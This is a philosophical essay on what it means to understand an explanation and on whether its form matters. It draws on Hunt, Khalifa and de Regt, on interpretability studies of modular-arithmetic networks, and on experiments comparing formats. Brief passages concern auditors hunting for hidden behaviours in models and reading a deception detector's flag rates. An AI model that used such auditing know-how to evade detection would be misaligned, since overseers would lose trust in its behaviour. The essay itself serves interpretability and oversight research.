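Hills says that someone with these abilities has "cognitive control" over p and q. The memoriser has almost none. The predictor can draw conclusions from the description, including about new inputs. Answering the removal question also requires a conclusion about a similar case, if the network without component A counts as similar enough.

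The last two abilities involve reasoning from a result back to its cause, and even the intervener may not have them. Suppose he finds a damaged copy of the network that outputs yes whenever inputs 3 and 4 differ and ignores inputs 1 and 2. He should be able to suggest that component A is stuck on "no match", and ideally he would also see that a fault in C could produce the same pattern. Someone can be good at predicting the effects of a known change and still be bad at this kind of diagnosis. Yet an auditor searching for a hidden behaviour usually starts with odd outputs and has to work out what caused them.

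Henk de Regt adds that the theory behind an explanation must be intelligible to the scientists who use it. His test is whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, they can see without calculating the path of any molecule that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

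An auditor would pass de Regt's test if she saw immediately that swapping inputs 1 and 2 can make no difference, but not if she got each prediction by working mechanically through components A, B and C. The difference hardly matters with three components, but in a circuit with hundreds of nodes an auditor might be able to trace the computation for any given input and still have no idea what to expect from the next one. De Regt was writing about scientific theories, so applying his test to a description of one circuit stretches it slightly.

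His definition is also the only one of these that explicitly includes form. He calls a theory intelligible in one or more of its representations, to scientists with particular skills, so the same theory can be intelligible in one notation but not in another.

None of these abilities is specific to people, so an examiner can ask an investigator agent the same questions without first deciding whether language models have minds. Reciting an explanation is even weaker evidence of understanding from an agent than from a person, since a language model can repeat a description that is still in its context. An examiner also cannot rely on a reader's feeling of having understood.

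### Abilities in explainable AI

Ability accounts of understanding suit explainable AI because designers can test whether users have an ability. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves, uses Speith and colleagues' definition, under which a member of the intended audience understands something if and only if they have "one or several" abilities related to understanding it. These abilities range from recognising what a piece of information refers to, through assessing, predicting, intervening and explaining, to designing the thing oneself.

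The paper distinguishes understanding how information is presented (comprehensibility) from understanding its content (interpretability). This distinction is useful when testing an explanation on auditors. An auditor who doesn't know what the arrows in a circuit diagram stand for needs a better key. If the auditor can read the arrows but can't see what follows from them, the problem is in understanding the content, although a different layout might help with that too.

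Taken literally, though, "one or several" sets the standard too low. The memoriser recognises what the words refer to, so he would count as understanding the circuit, just as the intervener does. The definition works better if whoever commissions the audit first decides which ability the task requires. Auditors looking for a hidden behaviour must reason from outputs to causes. To rule one out, they must judge what the network would do on untested inputs and notice if the description covers only part of the network. If they report to a board, they must explain the finding in their own words, and the board members must be able to follow it.

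### Do the abilities add anything?

Khalifa doubts that understanding needs a separate account in terms of abilities. When critics mention students who have learned a correct explanation by heart, he replies that these students do have some understanding but lack further knowledge, such as more causal or theoretical detail, or more and better explanations. He also argues that people already use the abilities his opponents list when they explain things. To explain an event properly, a person has to think of possible causes, weigh them against each other and judge what would have happened without them. If he is right, a good theory of explanation already covers these abilities.

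Khalifa's argument is convincing for people who work out explanations themselves. Researchers who discover a circuit typically remove components and see what changes, so they would almost certainly pass the intervener's test. But auditors often receive explanations produced by other people or language models, and receiving an explanation doesn't give them the skills needed to produce it. The argument shows at most that someone who could have explained the network understands it, and the memoriser could not have produced the explanation they have.

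Khalifa's claim about further knowledge is harder to assess. The intervener knows what would happen without component A and the predictor doesn't, but this fact follows from the description that both of them have. If conclusions that a reader draws count as additional explanatory knowledge, Khalifa can say that better understanding always comes with more knowledge. But then he hardly disagrees with Hills, because readers get the additional knowledge by using the abilities on her list. If only what the text conveys counts, he has to say that the predictor and the intervener understand the circuit equally well, which seems wrong. Josh Hunt challenges Khalifa on similar grounds, using theories that scientists have reformulated without changing their content.

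Giving the memoriser more detail would not solve his problem either. Suppose we add a sentence to the description saying what happens when component A is removed, and another for component B. He can memorise both sentences and answer those two questions, but he cannot work out what happens when both components are removed. The intervener can work out that C will then always receive two identical results and so always output yes.

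Khalifa could respond that the memoriser needs a longer list. For a network this small, a person with an extraordinary memory could in theory learn the answer to every question an examiner might ask. No question-and-answer test would then distinguish this person from the intervener, but it would be strange to say that the two understand the circuit equally well.

### Understanding as compression

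In "Understanding as Compression" (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. This account, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on, can explain the difference between having explanatory information and understanding it.

Four digits can be combined in 10,000 ways, so a complete list of the network's answers would have 10,000 entries each for the intact network, the network without component A and the network without component B. The person with the extraordinary memory stores all 30,000. The intervener understands the circuit better than that person does, because he can generate the same answers from a one-sentence description. The predictor can generate only the intact network's answers from that description.

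The memoriser shows why a short representation is not enough. He has the same sentence as the intervener but can't derive anything from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the original files but don't obviously help anyone understand the originals. Wilkenfeld deals with such cases by counting both the representation and the process a person uses to unpack it, and by counting only information that is useful in the context.

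On this account, changing an explanation's form could improve an auditor's understanding by giving them less to remember or by making what they remember easier to unpack. These two aims can conflict, since a very compact notation may be hard to unpack. The account also implies that the rule for the ten-input classifier is better than the table, because an auditor who knows the rule has far less to remember.

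### Signs of truth and aids to grasp

Short explanations may also be more likely to be true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask which of two competing explanations of a network researchers should prefer. The question is practical because two groups have published incompatible explanations of how the same model carries out an algorithmic task, and both seemed valid.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with a list of "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. They keep these apart from "explanatory values", the properties that researchers prize in practice. The virtues include accuracy, success with data that were not available when someone devised the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase the value of

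hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is a measure of how complex E is. If an explanation fits the data badly, someone can always patch it with a special exception, but the patch makes the explanation more complex and so has to improve the fit enough to be worth it. By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations do well on accuracy and poorly on unification, since researchers have mostly studied circuits one at a time and paid less attention to how they fit together.

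An explanatory virtue in this sense doesn't necessarily make an explanation easier to understand. Accuracy depends on what probabilities an explanation assigns to the data, so two descriptions of a circuit that make the same claims are equally accurate even if one is unreadable. Railton used "explanatory virtue" differently, to mean whatever makes something better as an explanation, but he didn't include ease of reading either.

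Simplicity is the virtue most likely to help a reader as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish several measures of it. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, and conciseness is its length in bits given a background theory B:

DL(E) = |E|_B

The choice between parsimony and conciseness affects what an auditor receives. Designers of sparse autoencoders usually aim for parsimony by keeping the number of active features low. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that designers who aim for conciseness can avoid splitting features unnecessarily and have a principled way to decide how many features to use. Avoiding needless splits would probably also leave an auditor with fewer near-duplicate labels to read, though they did not test this.

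Whether a concise explanation is easy to grasp depends on the background theory it assumes. In electronics, XNOR is the standard name for an operation that outputs yes when its two inputs are the same, so an engineer could describe component C as "A XNOR B". This is shorter than the description in words, and an auditor who knows the term will understand it immediately. Anyone else will have to look it up. Conciseness therefore helps a reader when the background theory contains only what that reader already knows, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the background theory as any particular reader's knowledge.

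The two kinds of merit come closest to coinciding in "compact proofs", a method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising. Researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Without an explanation, they would have to try all 10,000 inputs to the circuit. If the components work separately, as the description claims, they can check A on 100 pairs of digits, B on another 100 and C on the four possible combinations of results, a total of 204 checks. A shorter proof is evidence that the explanation has captured the mechanism, and saves work for a verifier with limited time. Nobody yet knows how to get informative results from this method on much larger models.

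In other cases a longer explanation helps the reader more. Suppose we add to the circuit description that, without component A, the network would answer yes exactly when inputs 3 and 4 differ. This sentence follows from the rest of the description, so it adds no content by the logical test, and it makes the description less concise. But it tells the predictor something about the circuit that she had not worked out herself.

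## The argument from equivalent reformulations

When two people differ in how well they understand something, Khalifa can usually reply by pointing to a fact about its causes that one of them knows and the other doesn't. To block that reply, a critic needs two people who have exactly the same explanation but understand the matter differently. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, finds such cases in physics, where theorists often write one theory in two mathematical forms and can translate each into the other without loss.

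His target is "explanationism", the view that a detailed enough account of scientific explanation covers everything philosophically important about understanding why something happens. His argument runs as follows:

1. Equivalent formulations of a theory agree completely about how the world is.
2. An explanation is a state of affairs in the world, such as the reasons why an event occurred.
3. So equivalent formulations give the same explanation of an event.
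4. Yet they can give different understanding of why the event occurred.
5. So understanding does not reduce to explanation.

Calling an explanation a state of affairs may sound odd, since in ordinary speech an explanation is something people say or write. Hunt replies in a companion paper, *Epistemic Dependence & Understanding*, that the choice of word doesn't matter. Someone who prefers to call the text the explanation can still agree that two texts refer to the same causes and laws.

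### The same motion in two forms

Imagine a puck that slides on a frictionless table and is tied to the centre by a spring. Its position is given by its distance r from the centre and its angle θ. Lagrangian mechanics describes the puck by its position and velocity, and starts from the function

L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) − V(r)

Here m is the puck's mass, V(r) is the energy stored in the spring, and a dot means "rate of change of". Hamiltonian mechanics uses momenta in place of velocities:

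H = p_r²/2m + p_θ²/2mr² + V(r)

A physicist can derive the puck's path from either function. The Lagrangian leads to one equation per coordinate, each involving an acceleration. The Hamiltonian leads to twice as many equations, but they involve only first rates of change.

The angle θ appears in neither function, because the spring's pull depends only on distance. Physicists call such a coordinate "ignorable", and its momentum, here the angular momentum p_θ, stays constant. In the Hamiltonian, the physicist can replace p_θ with a constant α, which leaves a problem about r and p_r alone. The Lagrangian instead contains the angular velocity θ̇, which varies because the puck circles faster when it is closer to the centre, so the physicist still has two coordinates to deal with. The physicist can eliminate the angle later, in the equations of motion, but substituting θ̇ = α/mr² into the Lagrangian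 gives the wrong sign for one of the forces.

Hunt concludes that the two functions organise the same content differently, and that this leads to a different understanding of how such a system moves.

He makes the same point about Feynman diagrams. To find out how likely particles are to scatter in a particular way, physicists add up the terms of a long series. Many of these terms contribute nothing, but someone working through the algebra discovers this only by calculating them. Drawing each term as a diagram adds no information about the particles, but it lets physicists skip the terms that contribute nothing, because those are the ones whose diagrams fall into disconnected pieces.

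### What one needs to know

One of Hunt's reasons for thinking that understanding differs in these cases is that a person can understand one formulation without understanding the other. This can't be sufficient, because a person can also understand an audit report without understanding its Finnish translation. Hunt's positive view, which he calls conceptualism, is stricter and holds that a reformulation changes understanding when it changes what we need to know, or what is enough for us to know, to present the explanation.

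Hunt illustrates this with the absolute value of a product, |xy|. One way to calculate it is to multiply x by y and then drop any minus sign, which requires knowing the sign of each number. Another is to use |xy| = |x||y|, which requires only the sizes of the two numbers. With −7 and 3, the first method produces −21 and then drops the minus sign, while the second multiplies 7 by 3.

His main case comes from chemistry. A nickel ion on its own has five outer orbitals with the same energy. When six water molecules surround it, the orbitals split into a group of three at one energy and a group of two at another, which helps to explain why the compound is green. A chemist can find this split by calculating the energies and counting the different values. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, lets a chemist derive it from the symmetry of the arrangement, without knowing the energies or the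 strength of the electric field. The same derivation covers an ion with eight neighbours at the corners of a cube, because a cube has the same symmetry as the octahedron formed by the six water molecules.

Conceptualism also explains why a change of notation is trivial. If we wrote "V" wherever we now write "5", every calculation would require the same knowledge as before. The same is true of swapping a right-handed coordinate system for a left-handed one. Hunt admits that it is hard to say precisely where trivial changes end, but his argument requires only some clear cases of nontrivial changes.

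This condition separates two kinds of redesign. Renaming "component A" as "component K" throughout a circuit description changes nothing that the auditor needs to know. Regrouping the components so that ten of them can be treated as one might let the auditor ignore what happens inside the group.

### Is it really the same explanation?

Some philosophers deny that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are on a par. Jill North favours the Hamiltonian version because it needs less mathematical structure, while Erik Curiel favours the Lagrangian version because he thinks it captures constraints that every classical system must satisfy. If either is right, the favoured formulation might explain better, and that would account for any difference in understanding.

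Hunt answers that Khalifa faces a dilemma. To show that rival accounts of understanding add nothing to explanation, Khalifa has to accept many kinds of explanation. But then he can hardly insist that only one of two intertranslatable formulations explains. If he accepts only one kind of explanation, he loses his reply to the rival accounts.

Hunt has since argued, with Carcassi and Aidala in *Hamiltonian Privilege* (2023), that Hamiltonian mechanics is more fundamental, in the sense that it covers more systems. A photon treated as a classical particle always travels at the same speed, so its path doesn't reveal how much momentum it has. The Hamiltonian version can handle this case, but the Lagrangian version can't, because it needs motion through space to fix the momentum, as it does for the puck. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, but restricts it to systems that both versions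 cover. Bradley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, extends the proof of equivalence to gauge theories, in which the equations leave some variables undetermined, though only after reformulating both versions.

One can also deny that the methods give the same explanation by raising the standard for what counts as one. Strevens holds that a genuine explanation leaves out every causal detail that makes no difference to the result. By that standard, only the group-theoretic account explains the three-two split, since the others include irrelevant details. Hunt replies that we cannot easily tell whether such strict standards of relevance are correct, whereas we can see that the methods require different knowledge. He argues only that nobody should adopt the strict standard just to rescue explanationism, and doesn't claim to refute Strevens.

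One could also count organisation as part of the explanation, as Hunt notes Railton and Salmon both did in passing. Hunt answers that knowing what suffices for a derivation differs in kind from knowing why the orbitals split or what would happen if the arrangement changed. That seems right, but if someone still wants to call organisation "explanatory information", the disagreement is largely about words. An auditor would have reason to care about organisation either way.

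### Is it really a difference in understanding?

An explanationist might say that a physicist who switches to the Hamiltonian learns about Hamiltonians but does not understand the puck any better. Hunt replies that to grasp an explanation, a person must represent it, and that any representation uses concepts. A nontrivial change in how someone understands the explanation therefore changes how they understand the event.

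This reply shows only that we need some concepts to understand the puck. Two different sets of concepts might still lead to the same understanding. The example itself makes a better case, because the simplified Hamiltonian teaches us a fact about the puck, that its in-and-out motion can be worked out without knowing its angle at any moment.

Perhaps the most natural objection is that one form is merely easier to use. Hunt agrees that some differences are only a matter of convenience, as when physicists leave out summation signs to save writing. But the signs of x and y are irrelevant to |xy| no matter who does the calculation or how skilled they are. Hunt considers what it suffices to know an objective property of a formulation, separate from any benefit to people with particular goals.

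The difference is objective, so Hunt has shown that a difference between two formulations need not be a quirk of individual readers. But a reader with unlimited time could discover from either formulation that the signs are irrelevant. Hunt may therefore not have found anything beyond what Larkin and Simon called a failure of computational equivalence, in which some inferences take less work in one form than in the other. He would say that the reduced work is a consequence of the difference, not the difference itself.

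Hunt's argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that only facts about causes and laws can improve understanding. It is weaker if Khalifa thinks the conclusions a reader draws can also improve understanding, because the physicist with the Hamiltonian then knows more.

Khalifa does not appear to have answered Hunt in print, although Hunt thanks him for comments in the published version, *Understanding and Equivalent Reformulations* (2021). But Khalifa has moved closer to de Regt, who holds that a theory can be intelligible in one representation and not in another. *Should Friends and Frenemies of Understanding be Friends?* (Khalifa 2023) argues that de Regt's account substantially improves Khalifa's own account of how scientists consider possible explanations. This might give form a role in Khalifa's theory too, because a scientist has to consider an explanation in some representation.

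### A network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood neural networks provides a test of Hunt's argument outside physics. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how small transformers learn modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). In the standard version of the task, the network adds two numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is one full lap plus 37.

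These networks memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly begin to get new examples right, a behaviour called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network is more gradual. A general method for adding develops while the network still relies on memorised answers, and the components that did the memorising disappear later. They analysed the weights and activations and disabled parts of the computation to confirm their account of the method.

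Later authors have described this method in two ways. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets it out in trigonometric formulas. For an input pair a and b, the network first computes cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb, where ω is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. It then combines them:

u = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

v = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

Each possible answer c gets the score

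u cos ωc + v sin ωc

The network does this for several values of ω, adds the scores and picks the c with the highest total. As *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes, each score equals cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same method as turning a point around a circle. The point starts at three o'clock and turns through an angle proportional to a, then through one proportional to b. To test a candidate c, the method turns the point back through the angle for c and checks how close it lands to its starting position. With the smallest ω, each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, so a sum above 112 wraps around automatically. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly treats sines and cosines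 as the means of carrying out the rotations.

The two descriptions are equivalent as long as the second specifies that the network stores a point on the circle as its horizontal and vertical coordinates. After the two forward turns, those coordinates are u and v. An experimenter could convert either description into the other.

Now suppose an auditor wants to know how the scores for 100 + 50 compare with those for 0 + 37. With the rotation description, the auditor can see immediately that all the scores are the same. Lowering the first number by 100 and raising the second by 100 shortens one turn and lengthens the other by the same amount, so the point ends up in the same place. The second number is now 150, which is the same position as 37.

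With the products, the auditor has to replace a with a − d and b with b + d, then expand. The formula for u becomes eight products. Four of them cancel, and the other four reduce to the original two because cos²ωd + sin²ωd = 1. The auditor then has to do the same for v.

Anyone who knows that the network adds correctly already knows that it will answer 37 both times, but not how it will score the other 112 candidates. A network that had memorised its answers could get both sums right and have a different runner-up for each. The auditor learns from either form of the mechanism's description that the two sums must also have the same runner-up.

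The two descriptions meet Hunt's condition for a nontrivial reformulation. The rotation form makes it plain that the total turn determines every score, whereas the product form uses four separate numbers for each ω. But the product form directly shows that the network has to multiply numbers from different inputs, which is useful to an auditor who wants to find and disable that step. Working this out from the rotations takes a derivation. A mathematician might recognise u and v as the formulas for adding angles and see the rotation immediately, in which case the choice of form would hardly matter.

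Neither form helps if the network uses some other method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues called the rotation method the "clock" and found that some networks learn an alternative they named the "pizza". A single network can also run several methods in parallel. An auditor has to find out which methods are present before deciding how best to describe them.

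### Multiplication in the wrong notation

The choice of form determines how much work one inference takes in the addition network, but in networks that multiply modulo a prime, it seems to have hidden the mechanism from researchers altogether. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier analyses applied the Fourier transform used for addition and found that these networks drew on a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested that multiplication used a different and less interpretable algorithm. The paper instead applied a transform suited to multiplication and found that only a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups.

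The network converted multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does with logarithms. Multiplication modulo 7 is a small example. The powers of 3, from the first to the sixth, are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A network that has learned these exponents can add them on a circle of six steps, using the same kind of rotation as before.

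For nonzero inputs, anyone can calculate the few clear frequencies from the dense mixture, or the reverse, without looking at the network again. The earlier researchers therefore had the information, but in a form that hid the pattern. Hunt includes Fourier transforms among his standard examples of compatible formulations, and the two sets of frequencies look like a striking example. The equivalence covers only the frequencies, though. The new explanation also includes the claim that the network multiplies by adding exponents, so it has more content than the old one.

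### Rival accounts are not reformulations

Modular addition is a group operation, which combines two elements of a set to give a third and can always be undone. Combining shuffles of five cards is another. There are 120 possible shuffles, and any two in succession have the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network has to identify.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) generalised the account of addition to other groups. It proposes that the network represents each input as a matrix (a grid of numbers), in effect multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, these matrices are the rotations.

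*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) proposed a different mechanism for networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards. It found neurons that respond to cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move card 1 to position 3.

A simplified neuron of this kind could check whether two shuffles together move card 1 to position 4. The first shuffle contributes the number of the position where it puts card 1. The second contributes the negative of the number of the position whose card it moves to position 4. If the first shuffle puts card 1 in position 3 and the second moves the card in position 3 to position 4, the contributions are 3 and −3, which add up to zero. The sum is zero exactly when the two shuffles together move card 1 to position 4. With enough such checks, a network could identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

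The matrix and coset accounts are the incompatible explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi had in mind. For Hunt, formulations are compatible only if a person can believe them all at once, and nobody can consistently believe that both accounts correctly describe how the same network reaches its answers. Their experimental predictions also differ. If the simplified neuron is real, replacing the first shuffle with another that puts card 1 in the same position should leave that neuron's input unchanged, but the matrix account alone does not imply this.

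A clearer diagram might make one account easier for an auditor to follow, but that would be no reason to think it true. Stander and colleagues ran causal experiments to test their account, and its central observation is the coset pattern. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu et al., 2024) points out that this pattern guarantees perfect accuracy only under several further conditions, and that Stander and colleagues did not explicitly investigate how far these hold.

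### Partial explanations of large models

Hunt's argument can still apply to explanations of large language models, even though most have gaps and approximations, because he needs two descriptions to be equivalent to each other, not to the whole network. For example, if a circuit covers only part of a model's behaviour, a diagram and a text that make the same claims about that circuit can still differ in what an auditor needs to know to use them.

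In practice, though, changing an explanation's form often changes its content too, as when a circuit diagram replaces a list of feature labels. If auditors then do better or worse, Khalifa can attribute the difference to what they now know about the network, and Hunt's argument doesn't apply.

Partial explanations also limit what an auditor can safely infer. In the addition network, the total turn determines the scores only if nothing else affects them. The memorising components can still affect the scores until the network has removed those components. An auditor who concluded before then that 100 + 50 and 0 + 37 must have identical scores could be wrong. An auditor using the product form could make the same mistake, but would need more algebra to get there.

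Hunt treats what it suffices to know as a property of the formulation, so his argument gives no estimate of how much a particular auditor will gain from a better formulation. Someone who has forgotten their trigonometry may need the rotations to answer the question about the two sums. An investigator agent that can quickly expand eight products may do equally well with either form.

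## Experiments that vary the form of an explanation

If Hunt is right, a reader can need less effort to understand one form of an explanation than another, but we can't infer from his argument how much better real readers would do. To find out, an experimenter has to give comparable readers the same content in different forms and test what they understand. The experiments closest to this design use medical statistics and small classifiers. User studies of AI explanations have looser controls, and their results conflict on whether form matters.

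### How to measure grasp

Experimenters can test readers by asking them to predict what a model will do with an input they haven't seen. "Simulatability" is how well people can predict a model's outputs. For example, a reader who has grasped the ten-input classifier's rule (at least three of inputs 1 to 5, but not both 7 and 9) will predict a rejection when inputs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 are on.

An examiner can also ask the reader what-if questions, such as whether the classifier would still reject that application if input 9 were off (it would approve it). Or the examiner can plant a mistake in the explanation or the model and see whether the reader notices, which is closer to what auditors do.

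Time also matters, because two forms may lead readers to the same answers at very different speeds. Measuring only accuracy would miss this failure of computational equivalence. Finally, an experimenter can ask people how well they understood the explanation, which is the easiest measure to collect but the least reliable.

Readers can often guess a model's output without any help, so researchers compare their accuracy with what it would have been anyway:

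explanation utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If readers predict 80% of outputs correctly with an explanation and 65% without it, its utility is 15 percentage points. This is the uplift from the explanation on a prediction task. It doesn't reveal whether the explanation's form contributed anything, because readers with an explanation also have more information than readers without one. For that we need to compare two forms, A and B, of the same explanation:

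utility of A − utility of B = accuracy with A − accuracy with B

If both groups of readers would have been equally accurate without an explanation, that baseline accuracy cancels out when we compare the two forms. An experiment on form can therefore omit a no-explanation group, but then it can't show whether either form helped.

Researchers choose among these measures rather freely. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies up to May 2022, Ma (2024) complains that studies with similar goals evaluate explanations in different ways. So when two studies reach different conclusions about form, they may have measured different things.

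### Counts and percentages

The best-known experiments on form concern a problem that doctors face. Suppose the probability that a 40-year-old woman at a routine screening has breast cancer is 1%. If she has cancer, the probability of a positive test is 80%, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6%. A woman tests positive. How likely is she to have cancer? When David Eddy put a problem like this to 100 physicians, 95 estimated between 70% and 80%.

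The correct answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

p(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The same facts look much simpler as counts. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990 women, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 7.8%. Psychologists use the term "natural frequencies" for counts like these, which all refer to one population and have not been rescaled to percentages.

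In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest percentage point or so and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems with probabilities and 46% with frequencies, and they did better with frequencies on all 15 problems.

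Both versions had nearly the same content, since anyone can convert the percentages into counts per 1,000 women, or the reverse, with a little rounding. The phrase "out of every 1,000" also keeps the counts from revealing how many women the researchers had examined. The frequencies leave the reader less work because the writer has already applied the 80% to the women with cancer and the 9.6% to the rest. By the data processing inequality, those multiplications can't add Shannon information, yet doing them in advance nearly tripled the number of correct solutions.

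In a second experiment with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that describing groups of women instead of one woman's chances did not improve the students' reasoning. Students used a correct method in 60 of 540 answers when they read sentences like "80% of women with cancer will test positive", and in 66 of 540 when they read sentences like "the probability is 80% that she will test positive". Both versions require the same multiplications, so this result supports the idea that a format helps by saving the reader calculation.

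A shorter version of the problems gave only two facts, either as probabilities (10.3% of women test positive, and 0.8% both have cancer and test positive) or as the matching counts of 103 and 8 per 1,000. The student had to relate just two numbers in either format, but 28% succeeded with probabilities and 50% with frequencies, so saved multiplications can't explain the gap.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage varied the form of the question along with the form of the facts, which might explain some of the difference in their results. Students given probabilities had to say how likely one woman was to have cancer, so they had to think of dividing 0.8 by 10.3. Students given frequencies had to fill in "___ out of ___", and both numbers were already on the page.

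Later experiments confirm the effect but suggest that it is usually smaller. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers and found that frequencies helped on average. They helped less in the short versions and when both groups also had a visual aid. They also helped less when a problem stated in frequencies asked for a frequency as the answer, which counts against the suspicion that most of the gain came from the easier question.

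*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a published meta-analysis in which the overall success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with frequencies. Most people therefore failed even with frequencies. Many participants in Weber and colleagues' own study turned the frequencies back into probabilities before they started calculating. An auditor might likewise translate an unfamiliar diagram into a form they know and lose whatever advantage the diagram offered.

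Frequencies help even readers with professional training. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians reached the correct answer 46% of the time with frequencies, and that frequencies helped on each of four diagnostic tasks. Numerical skill may matter more than professional training, since readers who are poor with numbers seem to gain less from frequencies.

The same arithmetic applies when auditors use automated detectors. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and a detector flags 80% of the deceptive answers and 9.6% of the honest ones. An auditor who reads these three percentages may think that a flagged answer is probably deceptive. If the auditor reads instead that 8 of every 103 flagged answers are deceptive, it is clear that most flags are false alarms.

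### Tables, trees and rules

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested whole classifiers, which are closer to what an auditor reads than three numbers restated as natural frequencies. A decision tree leads the reader through yes-or-no questions. A list of rules states the conditions for each decision in words or symbols. A decision table sets out the conditions in columns and can merge cases that lead to the same decision, so it may be far shorter than the 1,024-row table for the ten-input classifier.

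Decision tables, decision trees and if-then rules can all express the same classifier exactly. Huysmans and colleagues asked business students to use each format to classify cases and answer questions about the classifier. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, which they also found easiest to use.

This doesn't mean that auditors should always have tables. Many of the questions required the reader to find the case that applied, which is easy with a table. A rule may still be faster for questions about all the cases at once, such as whether input 8 of the ten-input classifier ever matters. The classifiers were also small enough to fit on a page.

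*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage et al., 2019) varied the complexity of explanations but kept them all in one format, a set of if-then rules. Online workers read rules about the tastes or medical needs of imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict the model's output, check whether a given output agreed with the rules, or say whether a change to the input would change the output.

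In one study, researchers made the rules longer, added new concepts, or repeated terms in more of the rules. Readers took longer as the rules became more complex, but their accuracy changed much less. New concepts slowed them the most, and repeated terms had less effect. These results are mostly not about form, because a longer set of rules usually has more content.

Lage and colleagues did hold the content fixed in one comparison. They either defined a new concept on a separate line and then used its name, or wrote its full conditions wherever the rules needed them. For the ten-input classifier, this is the difference between these two versions:

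- An application is "flagged" if inputs 7 and 9 are both on. Approve if at least three of inputs 1 to 5 are on and the application is not flagged.
- Approve if at least three of inputs 1 to 5 are on and inputs 7 and 9 are not both on.

Readers were faster when the conditions were written out than when they were given a named concept. With a name, they had to look up or remember the definition before they could apply it. A name is probably more useful to a reader who meets it dozens of times, as an auditor might with the name of a feature, but these exercises were too short for readers to get used to the new words.

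### Charts, rules and sentences about AI predictions

Two user studies of AI explanations appear to reach opposite conclusions about form. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* that format often matters more than content. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*.

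Rago and colleagues tested explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One method, Occlusion-1, explains an estimate by resetting each of the patient's features in turn to the value for a healthy 40-year-old:

importance of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i reset)

Here f(x) is the estimated risk for patient x. One imaginary patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has trouble swallowing, has an estimated risk of 31.9%. Without the swallowing problem, the estimate would fall by 30.8 points to about 1%. The other method, SHAP, averages such changes over many combinations of the other features, so its numbers are harder to interpret.

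Participants saw SHAP explanations as charts. Half of the participants also saw Occlusion-1 explanations as charts, and the other half saw them as text. The Occlusion-1 chart and text had the same introduction and listed the same six features with the same values, so they differed only in form. The SHAP chart had different content.

Among 94 members of the public, those who read the Occlusion-1 text rated their understanding at 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.5 for those who saw the chart. Among 69 medical students, the averages were 6.7 for the text and 6.8 for the chart. Neither group clearly trusted one form more than the other. The only direct evidence that form mattered is therefore the higher self-rated understanding among members of the public who read the text.

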